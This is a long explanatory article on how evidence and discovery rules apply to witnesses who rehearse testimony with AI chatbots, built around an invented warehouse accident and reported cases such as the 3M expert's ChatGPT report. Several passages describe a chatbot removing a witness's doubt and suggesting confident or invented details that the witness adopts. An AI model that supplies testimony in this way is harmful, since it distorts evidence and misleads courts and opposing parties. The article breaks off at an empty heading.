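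Rule 37(e) sets the sanctions for lost electronic information in federal civil cases. It applies if a party should have preserved the information, lost it because she failed to take reasonable steps to keep it, and can't restore it or replace it from another source. A screenshot of the chat or a copy on her laptop may therefore prevent sanctions. If the loss harmed the other side, the judge can order measures no greater than necessary to cure the harm, such as another deposition or permission to tell the jury about the deletion.

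A judge can impose the most severe sanctions only after finding that a party intended to deprive the other side of the information. The judge can then tell the jury that it may or must presume the information was unfavourable to that party, or even decide the case against them. Carelessness isn't enough, so the courier should not face these sanctions if she forgot about Gemini's default setting. But the company would have strong evidence of intent if she deleted the practice session the same evening she received a request for her chats.

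Rulings on disappearing messages between people are the closest guide to how judges might treat deleted rehearsals. In *FTC v. Noland* (2021), the defendants learned of an investigation, switched to the messaging app Signal with automatic deletion, and then deleted the app before handing over their phones. An Arizona federal court allowed an inference against them. In the Google Play Store litigation, a California federal judge found in 2023 that Google had failed to preserve internal chats that its system deleted after 24 hours, and had intended to deprive its opponents of them. The messages in both cases concerned the conduct at issue. A practice session may be less important, but losing it could be serious if it contained the only early account of the horn.

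The dispute over Naomi Oreskes's prompts involved AI material that nobody had saved, but it isn't a precedent for these sanctions because the magistrate judge did not decide whether her team should have kept the missing prompts. The judge addressed what her side had to disclose and a possible false response.

Rule 37(e) applies only to parties. A non-party witness such as the warehouse employee usually has no duty to save his chats before he receives a subpoena, although his employer may have to tell him to keep any that it controls. If he then destroys chats covered by the subpoena, he risks being held in contempt of court. Destroying evidence to keep it out of a case can also be a crime.

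OpenAI has no general duty to save a witness's chats for somebody else's civil lawsuit. Federal investigators can require a provider to preserve existing records for 90 days, and renew the request once, while they seek a warrant. A civil litigant would normally need a court order. In the copyright litigation, Judge Wang ordered OpenAI to keep chats it would otherwise have deleted. Singh (2025), in *NYT to Search Deleted ChatGPT Logs After Court Victory Over OpenAI*, reports that OpenAI failed to overturn that order. The duty to keep new chats ended in September 2025. While it applied, a user could delete a practice session without knowing that OpenAI had to keep a copy for a lawsuit that didn't involve the user.

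## When a chat used to refresh memory must be shown

A witness may also have to show the other side a saved chat if she used it to refresh her memory. Suppose the courier can't remember when she first reported her back pain, and reads a chatbot's summary of her old emails to find out. Federal Rule of Evidence 612 may let the warehouse company see that summary, even though she prepared it for the lawsuit.

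No published ruling appears to have applied the rule to a chatbot log. The discussion of chatbots below is therefore an inference from older cases about notes, binders and timelines.

### What the rule gives an opponent

A witness who has forgotten something may look at a document and then testify from memory. The American Bar Association's *Recollections Refreshed Recorded* explains that the evidence is the testimony, not the document. But the witness may not have remembered anything and may only be repeating what she read. Rule 612 lets the opponent check by inspecting the writing, questioning the witness about it and putting the parts that relate to her testimony into evidence.

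Under the current text, reproduced in Counsel Stack's *Rule 612*, an opponent has these options whenever a witness refreshes her memory while testifying. If she refreshed it before testifying, the opponent has them only "if the court decides that justice requires" it. The drafters wanted to treat both situations alike. Their notes, in Justia's *Rule 612* (2012), quote the evidence scholar Wigmore's view that the risk "is just as great" in either. But a House committee made disclosure discretionary when the witness read the material before testifying, because it feared "fishing expeditions" through everything she had looked at while preparing. Most courts apply the rule to depositions as well as trials.

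To get a chat that the courier read before testifying, the company would have to show that:

- she used a writing;
- she used it to refresh her memory so that she could testify;
- it influenced her testimony.

The judge would then decide whether justice requires disclosure.

A saved chat log should easily count as a writing. According to Spencer Fane, the self-represented defendant in *Assini* compared using AI to jotting notes on a legal pad. That comparison helped him claim work-product protection, but a witness who relies on it can hardly deny that the log is a writing. Rule 612 covers any writing that refreshed the witness's memory, whoever composed it, including a chatbot's answers. The Jencks Act, by contrast, gives the defence in a criminal case only the witness's own statements.

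State rules differ most on writings that a witness reads before testifying. Minnesota Office of the Revisor of Statutes' *Rule 612. Writing Used to Refresh Memory* follows the federal model. Texas's *Rule 612. Writing Used to Refresh a Witness's Memory* (2025) lets the judge decide in civil cases but gives the opponent a right to the writing in criminal cases. Tennessee Courts' *Rule 612* and Virginia's *Rule 2:612 Writing or Object Used to Refresh Memory* (2012) mention only writings that a witness uses while testifying. In those two states, the company would need another ground to demand a log that the courier read at home.

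### *Sporck* and the lawyer's selection

Rule 612 can conflict with the work-product doctrine, because the papers a witness reads before testifying are often ones her side prepared or chose for the lawsuit. The best-known decision on the conflict concerned Charles Sporck, the president of National Semiconductor, whom investors had accused of securities fraud. Before his deposition, the defendants' lawyer showed him a selection of the hundreds of thousands of documents they had produced. The investors' lawyer asked whether Sporck had examined any documents, then demanded that the defence identify all those he had examined.

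In *Sporck v. Peil* (3d Cir. 1985), Judge Hunter ruled for Sporck. He held that the selection of documents was opinion work product, because a lawyer who picks a few documents out of thousands reveals how he sees the case. He also held that the investors' lawyer should have asked about the facts first, and then asked which documents, if any, had informed a particular answer. That way he would have learned only about documents that his own questions led to.

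The first holding helps the courier little if she practised alone, because no lawyer selected anything. It would help her if her lawyer had chosen the emails she pasted into the chatbot. The holding about the order of questions could help any witness. In her case, the company's lawyer would have to ask, "When did you first report the pain?" before asking, "Did you read anything that helped you remember that?"

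Commentators disagree about how much of *Sporck* survives. McGuireWoods' *Two Courts Deal with the Interplay of the Sporck Doctrine* says that most courts apply it, but describes a 2008 Illinois case in which the judge acknowledged the doctrine and ordered production anyway. Colorado Lawyer's *Refreshing Recollections Without Waiving Work Product Protections* (2024) reports that later trial courts have gradually weakened it. In 2013, for example, a federal court in Kansas made a party produce a CD of documents that its lawyer had chosen for a witness. Quoting the dissent in *Sporck*, the court reasoned that the choice showed only that someone thought a document might be useful, which is far from revealing a lawyer's opinion.

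### Courts that weigh the two interests

Most federal courts now weigh the opponent's need for the writing against the reasons for protecting it, according to Colorado Lawyer. A minority, including some in California, hold that a witness who reviews a protected document before a deposition automatically gives up the protection. That position is hard to reconcile with the House committee's statement that nothing in the rule should bar a claim of privilege.

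Many judges take their list of factors from Magistrate Judge Grimm's 1998 opinion in *Nutramax Laboratories, Inc. v. Twin Laboratories Inc*. Nutramax was suing more than twenty companies over its patents for a product called Cosamin. The patents could be invalid if Nutramax had sold Cosamin before 31 March 1992, and its witnesses were vague about the first sale. They had prepared to testify using documents that Nutramax's lawyers refused to identify. Nutramax had also discarded records that might have settled the question.

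Grimm considered whether a witness spoke from personal knowledge or on a company's behalf, how important the disputed issue was, and how long ago the events happened. He also considered when the witness read the documents, how many there were, who had written them, whether they contained a lawyer's thinking, and whether the other side already had them. Finally, he considered whether there was credible concern that someone had manipulated, hidden or destroyed evidence. He ordered Nutramax to produce the eleven documents that its vice-president of marketing had reviewed. The defendants already had them, but would have struggled to find them among thousands of others.

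Several of these factors favour disclosing the courier's log. Her deposition is eighteen months after the accident, the case may depend on whether the horn sounded before the impact, and a log she made alone contains no lawyer's thinking unless she repeated her lawyer's advice. On the other hand, she is describing what she saw herself, and Grimm thought the need for disclosure was greater with witnesses who speak for a company or give expert opinions. He also saw less need to disclose papers that a witness wrote for litigation than papers written in the ordinary course of events.

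Attorney-client privilege does not always prevent disclosure either. *Rule 612 Revisited*, a column for lawyers, describes an early case in which a plaintiff had to produce written statements he had given his own attorney. Presnell on Privileges' *612 Waiver* (2019) reports that an in-house lawyer had to hand over a privileged memo reviewed before a deposition. Under decisions like these, the courier could lose protection for the account she wrote for her Monday meeting with her lawyer if she used it to prepare her testimony.

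### What the examiner has to establish first

Lawyers disagree about how much "foundation" (the preliminary facts that justify a demand) Rule 612 requires. Magistrate Judge Beatty decided this question in 2023 in *Cunningham v. McBride*, a federal case in southern Illinois. At his deposition, Dr McBride had to say how often a patient received care. He looked at his handwritten notes, said, "I will just read a few here," and read out fourteen dates.

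McBride's lawyers argued that the rule applied only if the questioning lawyer had first established that the witness couldn't remember and had then shown him the document. McBride had taken out the notes without prompting. Beatty rejected the argument because McBride had openly used the notes to answer a question. He added that even if the notes had been privileged or work product, McBride had waived the protection by reading from them.

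Some courts require more when the witness read the document beforehand. In *Africano et al v. Atrium Medical Corporation*, a federal court in northern Illinois followed the reasoning in *Sporck* and saw no basis for making a company reveal what its witness had reviewed, whether or not the documents had refreshed her memory on any specific point. The ruling is consistent with *Cunningham*, because everyone at McBride's deposition could see which answer came from his notes.

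A witness can't necessarily avoid the rule by denying that a document helped. In *Nutramax*, the company's president said he "didn't have any documents" that refreshed his memory of 1992, although most of the documents he had reviewed dated from that year. Grimm inferred that they had helped him, and said that otherwise any witness could avoid the rule by falsely denying that a document helped. The courier might deny that the chatbot had helped her, but a judge could doubt this if she recalled an exact date the morning after reading it in a summary.

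The closest AI ruling is *Jones v. Delta Air Lines*, in which the plaintiff consulted ChatGPT at her deposition. According to Berman, she said she was using it to learn how to proceed legally, as she would have used a lawyer sitting beside her. The judge told her not to use any AI platform or other person to help her answer. The dispute was about getting help during the questioning, not about whether Delta could read the chat. But if she had taken a date from the screen, Delta could have relied on *Cunningham* to demand that part of the chat.

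### Four uses of a chatbot

The answers below assume that the courier is testifying in federal court and that no lawyer took part in her chats.

| Use of the chatbot | Does it look like refreshing memory? | Does re-reading the log the night before change the answer? |
|---|---|---|
| Summarising old emails | Yes, if she then remembers the events | It strengthens the case for disclosure |
| Building a timeline | Yes, if she uses it to recall dates or their order | It strengthens the case, especially if she made the timeline for another purpose |
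| Practising delivery | No | Only if she re-reads facts that help her remember |
| Suggesting a detail that she adopts | Only if the suggestion revives a real memory | It gives the company better evidence that the log affected her answer |

The email summary is close to McBride's notes, which paraphrased medical records. The company may already have the emails, which is a reason not to order further disclosure. But the summary might use "injured" where the courier wrote "sore", and the company could find that change only by comparing the two. If she reads the summary and still remembers nothing, the summary has not refreshed her memory. She would only be repeating it, and a witness to the facts has to testify from personal knowledge.

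Beatty cites *Valvoline*, a 2014 California case in which a witness hid a timeline under some pages in his notepad, without his lawyer's knowledge, and looked at it while answering questions. The court applied Rule 612. A chatbot's timeline carries an extra risk, because if the courier types events in the order she remembers them, the chatbot may assume they happened in that order. A timeline that puts the horn before the impact only because she typed it first could settle the main dispute in the case, so the company would want to see what she had typed.

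Practising delivery is different because it need not involve memory. If the chatbot tells the courier to slow down, stop apologising and keep her answers short, the advice may change how she testifies, but Rule 612 applies only if she used the chat to refresh her memory. A mock cross-examination is less clear-cut, because a practice question such as "Where was your scanner?" might remind her that she had dropped it. The company could then ask for that exchange, but not for the advice about apologising.

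Suggesting a detail is the hardest use to classify. Suppose the courier has never mentioned floor markings, and the chatbot offers this answer: "I was standing behind the yellow safety line when I heard the horn." Many warehouses have such lines, so the chatbot could write the sentence without any information about this one. If reading it makes the courier remember the line, it has refreshed her memory. But if she adopts it because it sounds good, the rule's wording doesn't seem to cover the exchange, because she hasn't remembered anything. A witness who took her testimony from a chatbot could then keep the chat secret more easily than one whose memory it had refreshed.

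A judge has good reasons to avoid that result. A witness who testifies that she remembers the line is claiming a real memory, so the judge can treat the chatbot's sentence as something that may have refreshed it. Grimm also wrote that legitimate preparation does not extend to "manufacturing favorable testimony". Colorado Lawyer notes that in *United States v. Carey* (2009), the Fifth Circuit warned against using a document for "putting words in the mouth of the witness". The Commonwealth of Massachusetts' *Guide to Evidence Section 612* (2026) provides that when a witness uses a writing on the stand, an opponent may introduce it to prove that it gave the witness no legitimate help.

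The company would still have to connect the detail with the chat. It could point out that the line appears in none of her earlier accounts and that she admits practising with a chatbot the night before. The judge could then read the log privately. The courier's explanation may not settle the matter, since she might not know whether she remembered the line or got it from the chatbot.

### Re-reading the log the night before

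When the courier types her account of the accident, she is creating a writing, not consulting one. If she rereads the log the night before her deposition, she may be using it to refresh her memory, as the rule describes, because the timing suggests that she is reading it in order to testify. Grimm would not ordinarily have required disclosure of documents that a witness reviewed months earlier for another purpose, such as preparing court filings.

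Re-reading matters most if the log contains an early account in the witness's own words. A description she typed two days after the accident could easily remind her, eighteen months later, of details she had forgotten. The highest court in Massachusetts once called it "an artificial distinction" to let an opponent inspect notes that a witness uses on the stand but not notes she reads just before. Federal judges still have discretion over whether an opponent may inspect what a witness read before testifying, and looking at a document doesn't prove that it refreshed her memory.

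A successful demand does not always produce the whole log. In *Cunningham*, McBride had four pages of notes, and his lawyers had released two with everything but the dates blacked out. Beatty ordered him to produce those two pages in full, because McBride must have used the descriptions beside the dates to choose which dates to read. McBride could withhold the other two pages because nothing indicated that he had used them. Beatty relied on appeals court decisions that require disclosure of the passage a witness used and "other portions relating to the same subject matter". Other judges, including the one in *Valvoline*, have ordered less.

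On Beatty's approach, the courier can't protect an awkward message by re-reading only the polished answer below it. If she reads "The horn sounded after the impact" before her deposition, the company can argue that it also needs her earlier message saying she isn't sure, because both concern the same subject. Her worries about the old back injury concern a different subject, so the judge could remove them. If she looks at a printout during the deposition to answer a question about the horn, the company can demand the relevant part without having to persuade the judge that justice requires it.

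## Cross-examination about preparing with AI

The courier's lawyer can question the warehouse employee at trial about how he prepared, even if she never gets his chat log. How much she can achieve depends on whether she has the log or only his admission that he used a chatbot.

### An admission without the log

Suppose the company calls the employee at trial and he testifies, "The horn sounded first." On cross-examination, he agrees that he practised with ChatGPT. The courier's lawyer can bring out that he spent an hour on it, that the program played her part, and that it commented on his answers. The jury may then be less impressed by his fluency.

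But jurors may also expect a nervous witness to practise. If the cross-examining lawyer asks, "Did ChatGPT give you those words?" the witness can say that he doesn't remember, and she has nothing to contradict him with. The company's lawyer can then question him again, which is called redirect examination, and have him say that he was nervous and that nobody told him what had happened.

An admission does more damage if it contradicts an earlier denial. If the employee swore at his deposition that he had prepared without any help, the courier's lawyer can use that false answer against him whatever the chat contains.

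In *Villanueva*, the Nevada case about an expert's ChatGPT outline, Judge Traum withheld most of the expert's log from the other side. Mayer Brown's *Federal Court Splits On Disclosure Of Expert Witness AI Prompts* (2026) reports that she thought impeachment at trial could address many of the defendants' concerns about his reliance on AI. Such impeachment is easier with an expert, because he has to explain his method, while a bystander only has to say what he saw.

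A lawyer who only suspects that a witness used AI has even less to work with. In *Taction Technology v. Apple*, Apple argued that AI had generated an expert's corrected report because it contained more em dashes than the earlier version. The court called this evidence "unimpressive" and "unpersuasive", according to Scarinci Hollenbeck. A polished sentence in spoken testimony would be even weaker evidence, since the witness could have learned it from a lawyer.

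### A cross-examination with the log

The lawyer can use the log to compare the employee's first account with his testimony and to find the message where a phrase first appeared. In this invented example, the judge has removed the employee's message about the brake complaints, and the employee has just told the jury he is certain the horn came first.

The courier's lawyer asks the witness whether he was equally certain two weeks before his deposition. He says he was. She hands him the log and asks him to read what he typed when the chatbot asked about the horn. He reads, "Before, I think, but I could have it backwards." She asks whether, after typing that, he watched a video of the accident or spoke to anyone else who saw it. He did neither. She has him read the answer the chatbot suggested, "The horn sounded first," and asks, "Are those the words you used to this jury?" He agrees that they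 are. "And what did you type back?" He reads, "Much better, I'll say that." She sits down without asking why he became certain, because that would invite him to explain.

On redirect, the company's lawyer asks him to read his opening message, which he typed before the chatbot had written anything. The message also puts the horn before the impact. "Who first said the horn came first, you or the chatbot?" "I did." "How sure are you today?" "I think it came first. I shouldn't have said I was certain."

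The redirect saves part of his testimony. In the log, the chatbot removed his doubt, but he had already put the events in that order himself. The courier's lawyer could fairly argue to the jury that his certainty came from ChatGPT, but not that ChatGPT invented the order. If he had insisted on redirect that he was certain, he would have had to explain why, and the only explanation in the log is the suggested answer.

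A log can also show that a witness asked for a particular result. The employee asked only what to expect and whether the chatbot would play the lawyer. A request like "Make me sound sure" would be more useful to a cross-examiner, and "Make it sound as if the driver did nothing wrong" would be even harder to explain innocently. The law firm Bracewell notes that an expert's chats can record the expert's assumptions and thought process. A fact witness's chats are usually most useful to a cross-examiner where they show that the witness's account changed.

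### Proving what the witness typed

Before the jury sees a log, the lawyer has to offer enough evidence that it is genuine and that the witness wrote the prompts. The simplest proof is the witness's admission. If he says his son shares the account, the lawyer may need login records, or details in the messages that only the witness would know. A complete export is better than screenshots, which can omit messages or show an edited page.

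Under Federal Rule of Evidence 613, the lawyer can question a witness about an earlier statement without first showing it to him, though she must show it to the company's lawyer on request. She can't put the log itself into evidence as an inconsistent statement until he has had a chance to explain or deny it, unless the judge waives this requirement. AAJ's *Rule Changes Effective Dec. 1, 2024*, from an association of plaintiffs' lawyers, describes the requirement, and Utah Courts' *Rules of Evidence* describes a matching change to that state's rule. An earlier statement such as "I could have it backwards" is inconsistent enough with testimony such as "I am certain", even though the two don't flatly contradict each other.

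The jury may also need to know what it can use the message for. Hearsay is a statement made outside the current trial or hearing that a party offers to prove that what it asserts is true. Courts generally exclude it, with many exceptions. Until recently, a party in federal court could normally use a witness's unsworn inconsistent statement only to cast doubt on the witness. The U.S. Supreme Court (2026) changed Rule 801 by an order that took effect on 1 December 2026. AAJ's *Proposed Amendments to Federal Rule of Evidence 801(d)(1)(A)* (2024) explains that the change removes the requirement that the witness made the statement under oath in a formal proceeding.

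Suppose the bystander who drives for an unrelated delivery firm typed to a chatbot, two days after the accident, "The horn only went off once the courier was on the floor." At trial, he testifies that the horn came first. Under the old rule, the message could make jurors distrust him, but they couldn't treat it as proof that the horn was late. The new rule allows them to treat it as proof, so the message could decide the issue if no other evidence shows when the horn sounded. The new rule also covers lawsuits already under way on 1 December, as far as that is "just and practicable".

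The drafters considered the worry that informal statements are hard to prove. In their explanation, published by U.S. Courts, they answered that such statements are no harder to prove than any other unrecorded fact, and that a judge can take difficulties of proof into account. This is less of a concern for a saved chat than for a remark in a corridor, because the chat records the words and usually the date.

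State courts can differ. In Pennsylvania, the inconsistent statements that can prove a fact include verbatim electronic recordings of spoken statements and writings that the witness signed and adopted (*Part 8 · Hearsay*, rule and official comment). A recorded voice session might therefore qualify more easily than a typed one, since people don't ordinarily sign their prompts.

### The prompts of a party

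The courier's own chats are easier to use against her. Under Rule 801(d)(2), a party's statement isn't hearsay when the opponent offers it against her, so the company doesn't have to show that her message was sworn or inconsistent with anything. If she typed, "I was looking at my phone when the forklift reversed," the company can offer the message as proof of where she was looking. It doesn't need to give her a chance to explain first, although she can explain later. She can't use the same rule to introduce messages that help her.

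The company can face the same problem with its employees' messages about their work.

Rehearsals differ from ordinary admissions because people rehearsing sometimes type things they don't mean. The courier might deliberately give a terrible answer to see how the chatbot would attack it, or ask, "What if I'd been on my phone?" Neither is an account of what happened. A cross-examiner who reads out the sentence without the instruction that came before it would mislead the jury. Her lawyer can ask the judge to exclude the sentence or to have the rest of the exchange read.

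Rule 106 allows the second option. Its current text, in DRI's *Amendments to the Federal Rules of Evidence Effective December 1, 2023*, lets a party require any other part of a statement "that in fairness ought to be considered at the same time" to be introduced, even over a hearsay objection. The courier's lawyer could use it to add the instruction "Let me try a bad answer", but not to read out an hour of sympathetic messages about her injuries.

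### The chatbot's words

In the invented cross-examination, the courier's lawyer offers "The horn sounded first" to show that the employee read the sentence and repeated it, not to prove when the horn sounded. Words offered for their effect on the reader aren't hearsay, whoever or whatever wrote them, so that use should face no hearsay objection.

A party that offered the chatbot's words as true would raise a different problem, hearsay. Under the federal rules, only a person can make a hearsay statement. In *United States v. Lizarraga-Tirado* (2015), the Ninth Circuit held that a location marker Google Earth generated automatically was not hearsay, because no person had made the assertion. The same reasoning could apply to a chatbot's output, although that output also depends on what people, including the user, have written.

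Even if the output isn't hearsay, the side offering it would have to show that the process produces accurate results. ChatGPT's only information about the warehouse accident was what the employee typed, so its sentence adds nothing to the company's proof that the horn came first.

The witness's reply, "Much better, I'll say that," might turn the chatbot's suggestion into his own statement. The same question arises in criminal cases under the Jencks Act. Whether the sentence counts as an inconsistent statement or a party's admission depends mainly on whether he accepted it as true. "I'll say that" shows that he plans to use the sentence but doesn't confirm it as "That's what happened" would, though most jurors would probably see little difference.

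### Limits on unfair prejudice

Rule 403 lets a judge exclude relevant evidence if the danger of unfair prejudice, confusion or wasted time substantially outweighs its value. Because the danger has to be substantially greater, judges admit a good deal of embarrassing evidence.

The employee's doubt about the horn should easily pass this test. A question that only invites jurors to dislike people who use AI is less likely to pass, particularly if the witness just asked where to sit and what to wear. The courier's questions about her divorce in the same conversation would embarrass her without helping anyone decide who caused the accident. A judge could admit the messages about the horn and remove the others.

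Cross-examination about AI could also lengthen the trial. If the company's lawyer suggests that ChatGPT makes witnesses overconfident, each side may want an expert on language models, and the experts' testimony could take longer than the dispute about the horn. A judge could limit the lawyers to asking about what this witness typed, read and later said.

### When an early chat helps the witness

A witness usually can't support her testimony by showing that she said the same thing before. Rule 801(d)(1)(B) makes an exception when the other side suggests that she recently made up her account or changed it because of an improper influence or motive. In *Tome v. United States* (1995), the Supreme Court held that an earlier statement can answer such a charge only if the witness made it before the alleged influence or motive arose.

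The employee's opening message meets that requirement if the alleged influence is ChatGPT, because he typed it before ChatGPT had suggested anything. The message is consistent with his testimony about the order of events, but it ends with "I think", so it doesn't support his claim to be certain.

If the courier's lawyer instead accuses him of protecting his employer, the message is less useful because he already worked for the company and knew about the lawsuit when he typed it. He couldn't have described the accident before it happened, so the company may have no statement early enough to answer that accusation.

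Since 2014, the federal rule has also allowed a consistent statement to repair a witness's credibility after other kinds of attack. Suppose the company's lawyer tells the jury that the courier can't remember details after eighteen months. An account she typed two days after the accident could show that she remembered them then. It would be much more persuasive than her chat from the night before the deposition, when eighteen months had already passed. Using the earlier account could expose other messages on the same subject, so her lawyer would want to read the whole conversation first.

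### Whether jurors may hold a privilege claim against a witness

If a judge upholds a claim of attorney-client privilege, the jury ordinarily may not infer that the withheld communication was damaging. Several federal appeals courts have taken this view, including the Fourth Circuit in *Parker v. Prudential Insurance* (1990) and the Federal Circuit in *Knorr-Bremse v. Dana* (2004). California's Evidence Code forbids lawyers and judges to comment on a valid privilege claim and forbids jurors to draw an inference from it. A work-product claim should get similar treatment, because the protection would be worth little if using it counted as evidence of guilt or dishonesty.

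The courier's lawyers would normally argue about a privileged chat outside the jury's hearing. The company's lawyer shouldn't ask in front of jurors, "You won't let us see what you typed, will you?" The lawyer can still ask the courier whether she practised and how sure she is of the facts, and jurors can judge her answers as usual.

If the courier testifies that the log proves ChatGPT changed nothing, however, she is relying on the log, and the judge can either order her to produce it or strike the claim. The rule also doesn't protect someone who had no valid privilege or who deliberately destroyed the chat.

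The rules are different when a witness refuses to answer because the answer might incriminate her. If the company's lawyer asks the courier whether she had a chatbot invent her story, she might invoke the Fifth Amendment. In a civil case, *Baxter v. Palmigiano* (1976) allows an inference against a party who invokes it when there is other evidence against her. A criminal jury may not draw that inference from a defendant's silence. When a non-party such as the employee invokes it in a civil case, courts decide case by case whether the refusal may count against the company.

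### The 3M expert in the Watson Grinding trial

No published decision appears to describe a lawyer cross-examining a fact witness using a complete log of a chatbot rehearsal. In *R v FGD*, the lawyers had the suggested questions and answers but not the prompts. The best-documented confrontation over prompts, in *Montenegro Enterprises v. 3M Co.*, involved an expert witness. *Expert Witness's ChatGPT Use Highlights New AI Risks* (Shargel, 2026) discusses the case as a warning to litigators.

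An explosion at the Watson Grinding plant in Houston killed three people in 2020. Plaintiffs alleged that 3M had not properly serviced the plant's gas detection system, Koebler (2026) reports in *Show How 3M Is 0% at Fault*. Autenrieth, an engineer at KnightHawk Engineering, wrote a report for 3M about whether its technicians had met the expected standard of care. 3M's side hired him a few weeks before the trial, his first as an expert, according to *Controversia judicial por perito que usó inteligencia artificial en informe*, an article in the Puerto Rican newspaper Primera Hora that draws on CBS News.

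The plaintiffs' lawyers learned about Autenrieth's use of AI from a five-page document called "Citation Overlay". Scarinci Hollenbeck reports that it was among about 14,000 pages produced the day before his deposition, and that Will Moye, one of the lawyers, said he had used Claude to help search them. *'Expert witness' humiliated in $61 million lawsuit* (2026), an article from the conservative outlet Blaze Media that quotes the transcript, says a lawyer told Autenrieth that his chat was still publicly available online. He answered, "I have no idea how it works." The deposition stopped for three hours while the lawyers gathered the prompts, and his side produced about 350 pages of ChatGPT history.

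His first prompt told ChatGPT that 3M had retained him and said, "I need to show that 3M met the standard of care and why." After uploading case documents, he asked it to show how 3M was 0% at fault, and the draft report reached that conclusion. Primera Hora reports that he also asked what some machines were and how they worked, and wanted help undermining an opposing witness. At the deposition, he first denied that AI had written his report, then said it had helped with the format and other things.

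3M's lawyers decided not to call Autenrieth, so the plaintiffs did. Moye told the jury that Autenrieth had uploaded more than 200 case documents and signed a report that was 90% AI-written. Moye later told 404 Media that Autenrieth had admitted at trial that his prompts favoured 3M.

Autenrieth's side disputes that his opinions came from ChatGPT. 3M said that he had independently reviewed the facts and reached his own conclusions before using AI to help prepare the report. Nathan Knight, a vice president of KnightHawk, told Blaze Media that the published excerpts were selective, that AI hadn't replaced Autenrieth's engineering judgment, and that the plaintiffs had failed to stop him from giving his opinions to the jury.

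A chat log can't disprove all of this, because it doesn't record what Autenrieth read or thought before he typed. An expert may also reasonably ask for the strongest arguments on each side. But Autenrieth stated the conclusion he wanted in his opening prompt, before asking for an analysis, and his questions about how equipment worked give a cross-examiner reason to doubt his expertise. These are better grounds for attack than the percentage of words that came from ChatGPT. A cross-examiner could use the same technique on a witness who asks a chatbot for testimony that clears her employer, though a witness to an accident has a memory to compare with the log, while Autenrieth was giving an opinion.

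Published accounts disagree about his first name and how much of the report ChatGPT created. Scarinci Hollenbeck and Blaze Media call him Josh Autenrieth, while CBS News and Primera Hora call him Jason. "Josh" has somewhat better support because Blaze Media obtained a statement from his employer, and the CBS News and Primera Hora accounts are not independent of each other. CBS News reports the plaintiffs' claim that ChatGPT created more than 80% of the report, while Moye told the jury 90%. Both figures come from the plaintiffs' lawyers, and neither account explains how they measured the share. The court transcript and the signed report would be the best places to check the name and compare the wording.

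### What the 3M verdict can and can't show

In August 2026, the jury awarded $61.5 million to 24 survivors and put 30% of the responsibility on 3M, according to Arnold & Itkin's *Harris County Jury Awards $61.5 Million to Survivors of Watson Grinding Explosion* (2026), a press release from a law firm for the plaintiffs. *Jury Finds 3M Partially Responsible for Fatal 2020 Explosion, Awards $62.3M* (Casady, 2026) reports a slightly higher award and 30 plaintiffs.

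Nothing published shows which evidence decided the verdict. Jurors heard about the chats, but they also heard three weeks of testimony on other matters. Casady reports that they sent the judge four notes saying they were deadlocked at 9 to 3 before they reached a verdict. A Texas civil jury of twelve normally needs ten votes, so any evidence that changed one juror's mind could have been decisive.

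Juries had also ruled against 3M before Autenrieth wrote his report. Blaze Media lists a $38 million award to five victims in June 2025, and Jones (2025), in *Jury awarded $118 million in damages to 7 victims*, reports another that November. Moye Law Firm's *Jury Awards $118 Million to Victims of Watson Grinding Explosion* (2025) says that the November jury also found 3M liable for its part in the explosion. The average award per person was about $7.6 million in the first trial and $16.9 million in the second, but about $2.6 million in the trial with the ChatGPT evidence. Because the plaintiffs had different injuries and losses, the lower average doesn't mean that the chats helped 3M, and the size of the verdict can't be used to measure the harm the chats caused.

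### Help while the witness is answering

Autenrieth used ChatGPT before anyone questioned him, but Littiece Jones used it during her deposition in *Jones v. Delta Air Lines*. That raised a different problem because the opposing lawyer couldn't tell whether the answers were Jones's or ChatGPT's.

Jones was representing herself in an employment discrimination suit against Delta. Soon after her deposition began in January 2026, Delta's lawyer noticed that she seemed to be reading from her screen. Berman reports that the judge held an emergency video conference the same morning and ordered Jones to answer without ChatGPT or any other help.

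Jones had compared ChatGPT to a lawyer sitting next to her who could object to questions, but a lawyer at a deposition can't supply the testimony. The order didn't forbid her to practise with ChatGPT beforehand, and nothing in its reasoning suggests that she would have had to reveal such a session.

District Judge DeClercq dismissed the lawsuit in April because of Jones's failures in discovery, not because of ChatGPT. eDiscovery Today's *Case Where Plaintiff Tried to Use ChatGPT in a Deposition is Dismissed* (2026) explains that Jones had failed to produce documents, answer written questions fully or sign medical authorisations, despite extensions and repeated warnings. At her deposition, she admitted that she still had evidence she hadn't handed over.

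Remote questioning makes live help from AI harder to detect. In *Templeton v. Osceola*, a March 2026 federal case in Florida, the plaintiff had good reasons for wanting a remote deposition, but Berman reports that the judge was more persuaded by the defendant's objection that it couldn't monitor her use of AI. Lawyers who agree to a remote deposition can ask for a second camera, a view of the witness's screen, or a statement on the record that no other program is open.

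A break in the testimony is a less obvious case. The employee might give half his evidence on Monday and ask ChatGPT that evening how to repair a bad answer. The chatbot's advice can then address the questions that hurt him, even though he isn't receiving help while he testifies. Judges often restrict what witnesses may discuss during breaks, and a broad instruction not to discuss the testimony could cover a chatbot, but an order that expressly names chatbots would be safer. A witness excluded from the courtroom could also break an order by asking a chatbot to summarise other witnesses' testimony.

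The clearest example of live prompting is a London case in which the prompter was apparently human. In *UAB Business Enterprise v Oneta* (2026), a dispute over who owned a property company, Laimonas Jakstys gave evidence through an interpreter in January. Clyde & Co's *The risks posed by smart gadgets to the integrity of oral evidence* (2026) says that his long pauses made the opposing barrister suspicious. She and the interpreter then heard interference near him, and he turned out to be wearing smart glasses. Soon after he took them off, his phone began playing someone's voice aloud.

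Legal Futures' *High Court* reports that Jakstys blamed the voice on ChatGPT. Judge Agnello said the explanation "lacks any credibility". The call log showed several calls to a contact saved as "abra kadabra", the last one minutes before he entered the witness box. He claimed the contact was a taxi driver. She found that someone had coached him through the glasses but didn't decide who.

She rejected all of his evidence. His side lost and had to pay the defendants' costs on the indemnity basis, which gives the winner the benefit of any doubt about whether its costs were reasonable. The coaching was not the only reason, because she also found that other people had prepared his witness statements, and Solicitors Journal's *UAB Business Enterprise v Oneta Limited* explains that the decision depended partly on whether disputed documents were authentic. The barrister Saara Idelbi, quoted by Legal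 Futures, expects the next coach to be an AI. She points out that a program sending text to a pair of glasses might not produce the interference that exposed Jakstys.

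## What experiments show about chatbots, memory and trust

Lawyers who cross-examine a witness about a chatbot usually want jurors to conclude that the program altered the witness's memory, or that a person who needed its help deserves less trust. Psychologists have tested how chatbots affect memory, but they have not tested rehearsals of testimony. Research on trust is less directly relevant to witnesses because it mostly concerns teachers, designers and journalists.

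### The robbery experiment

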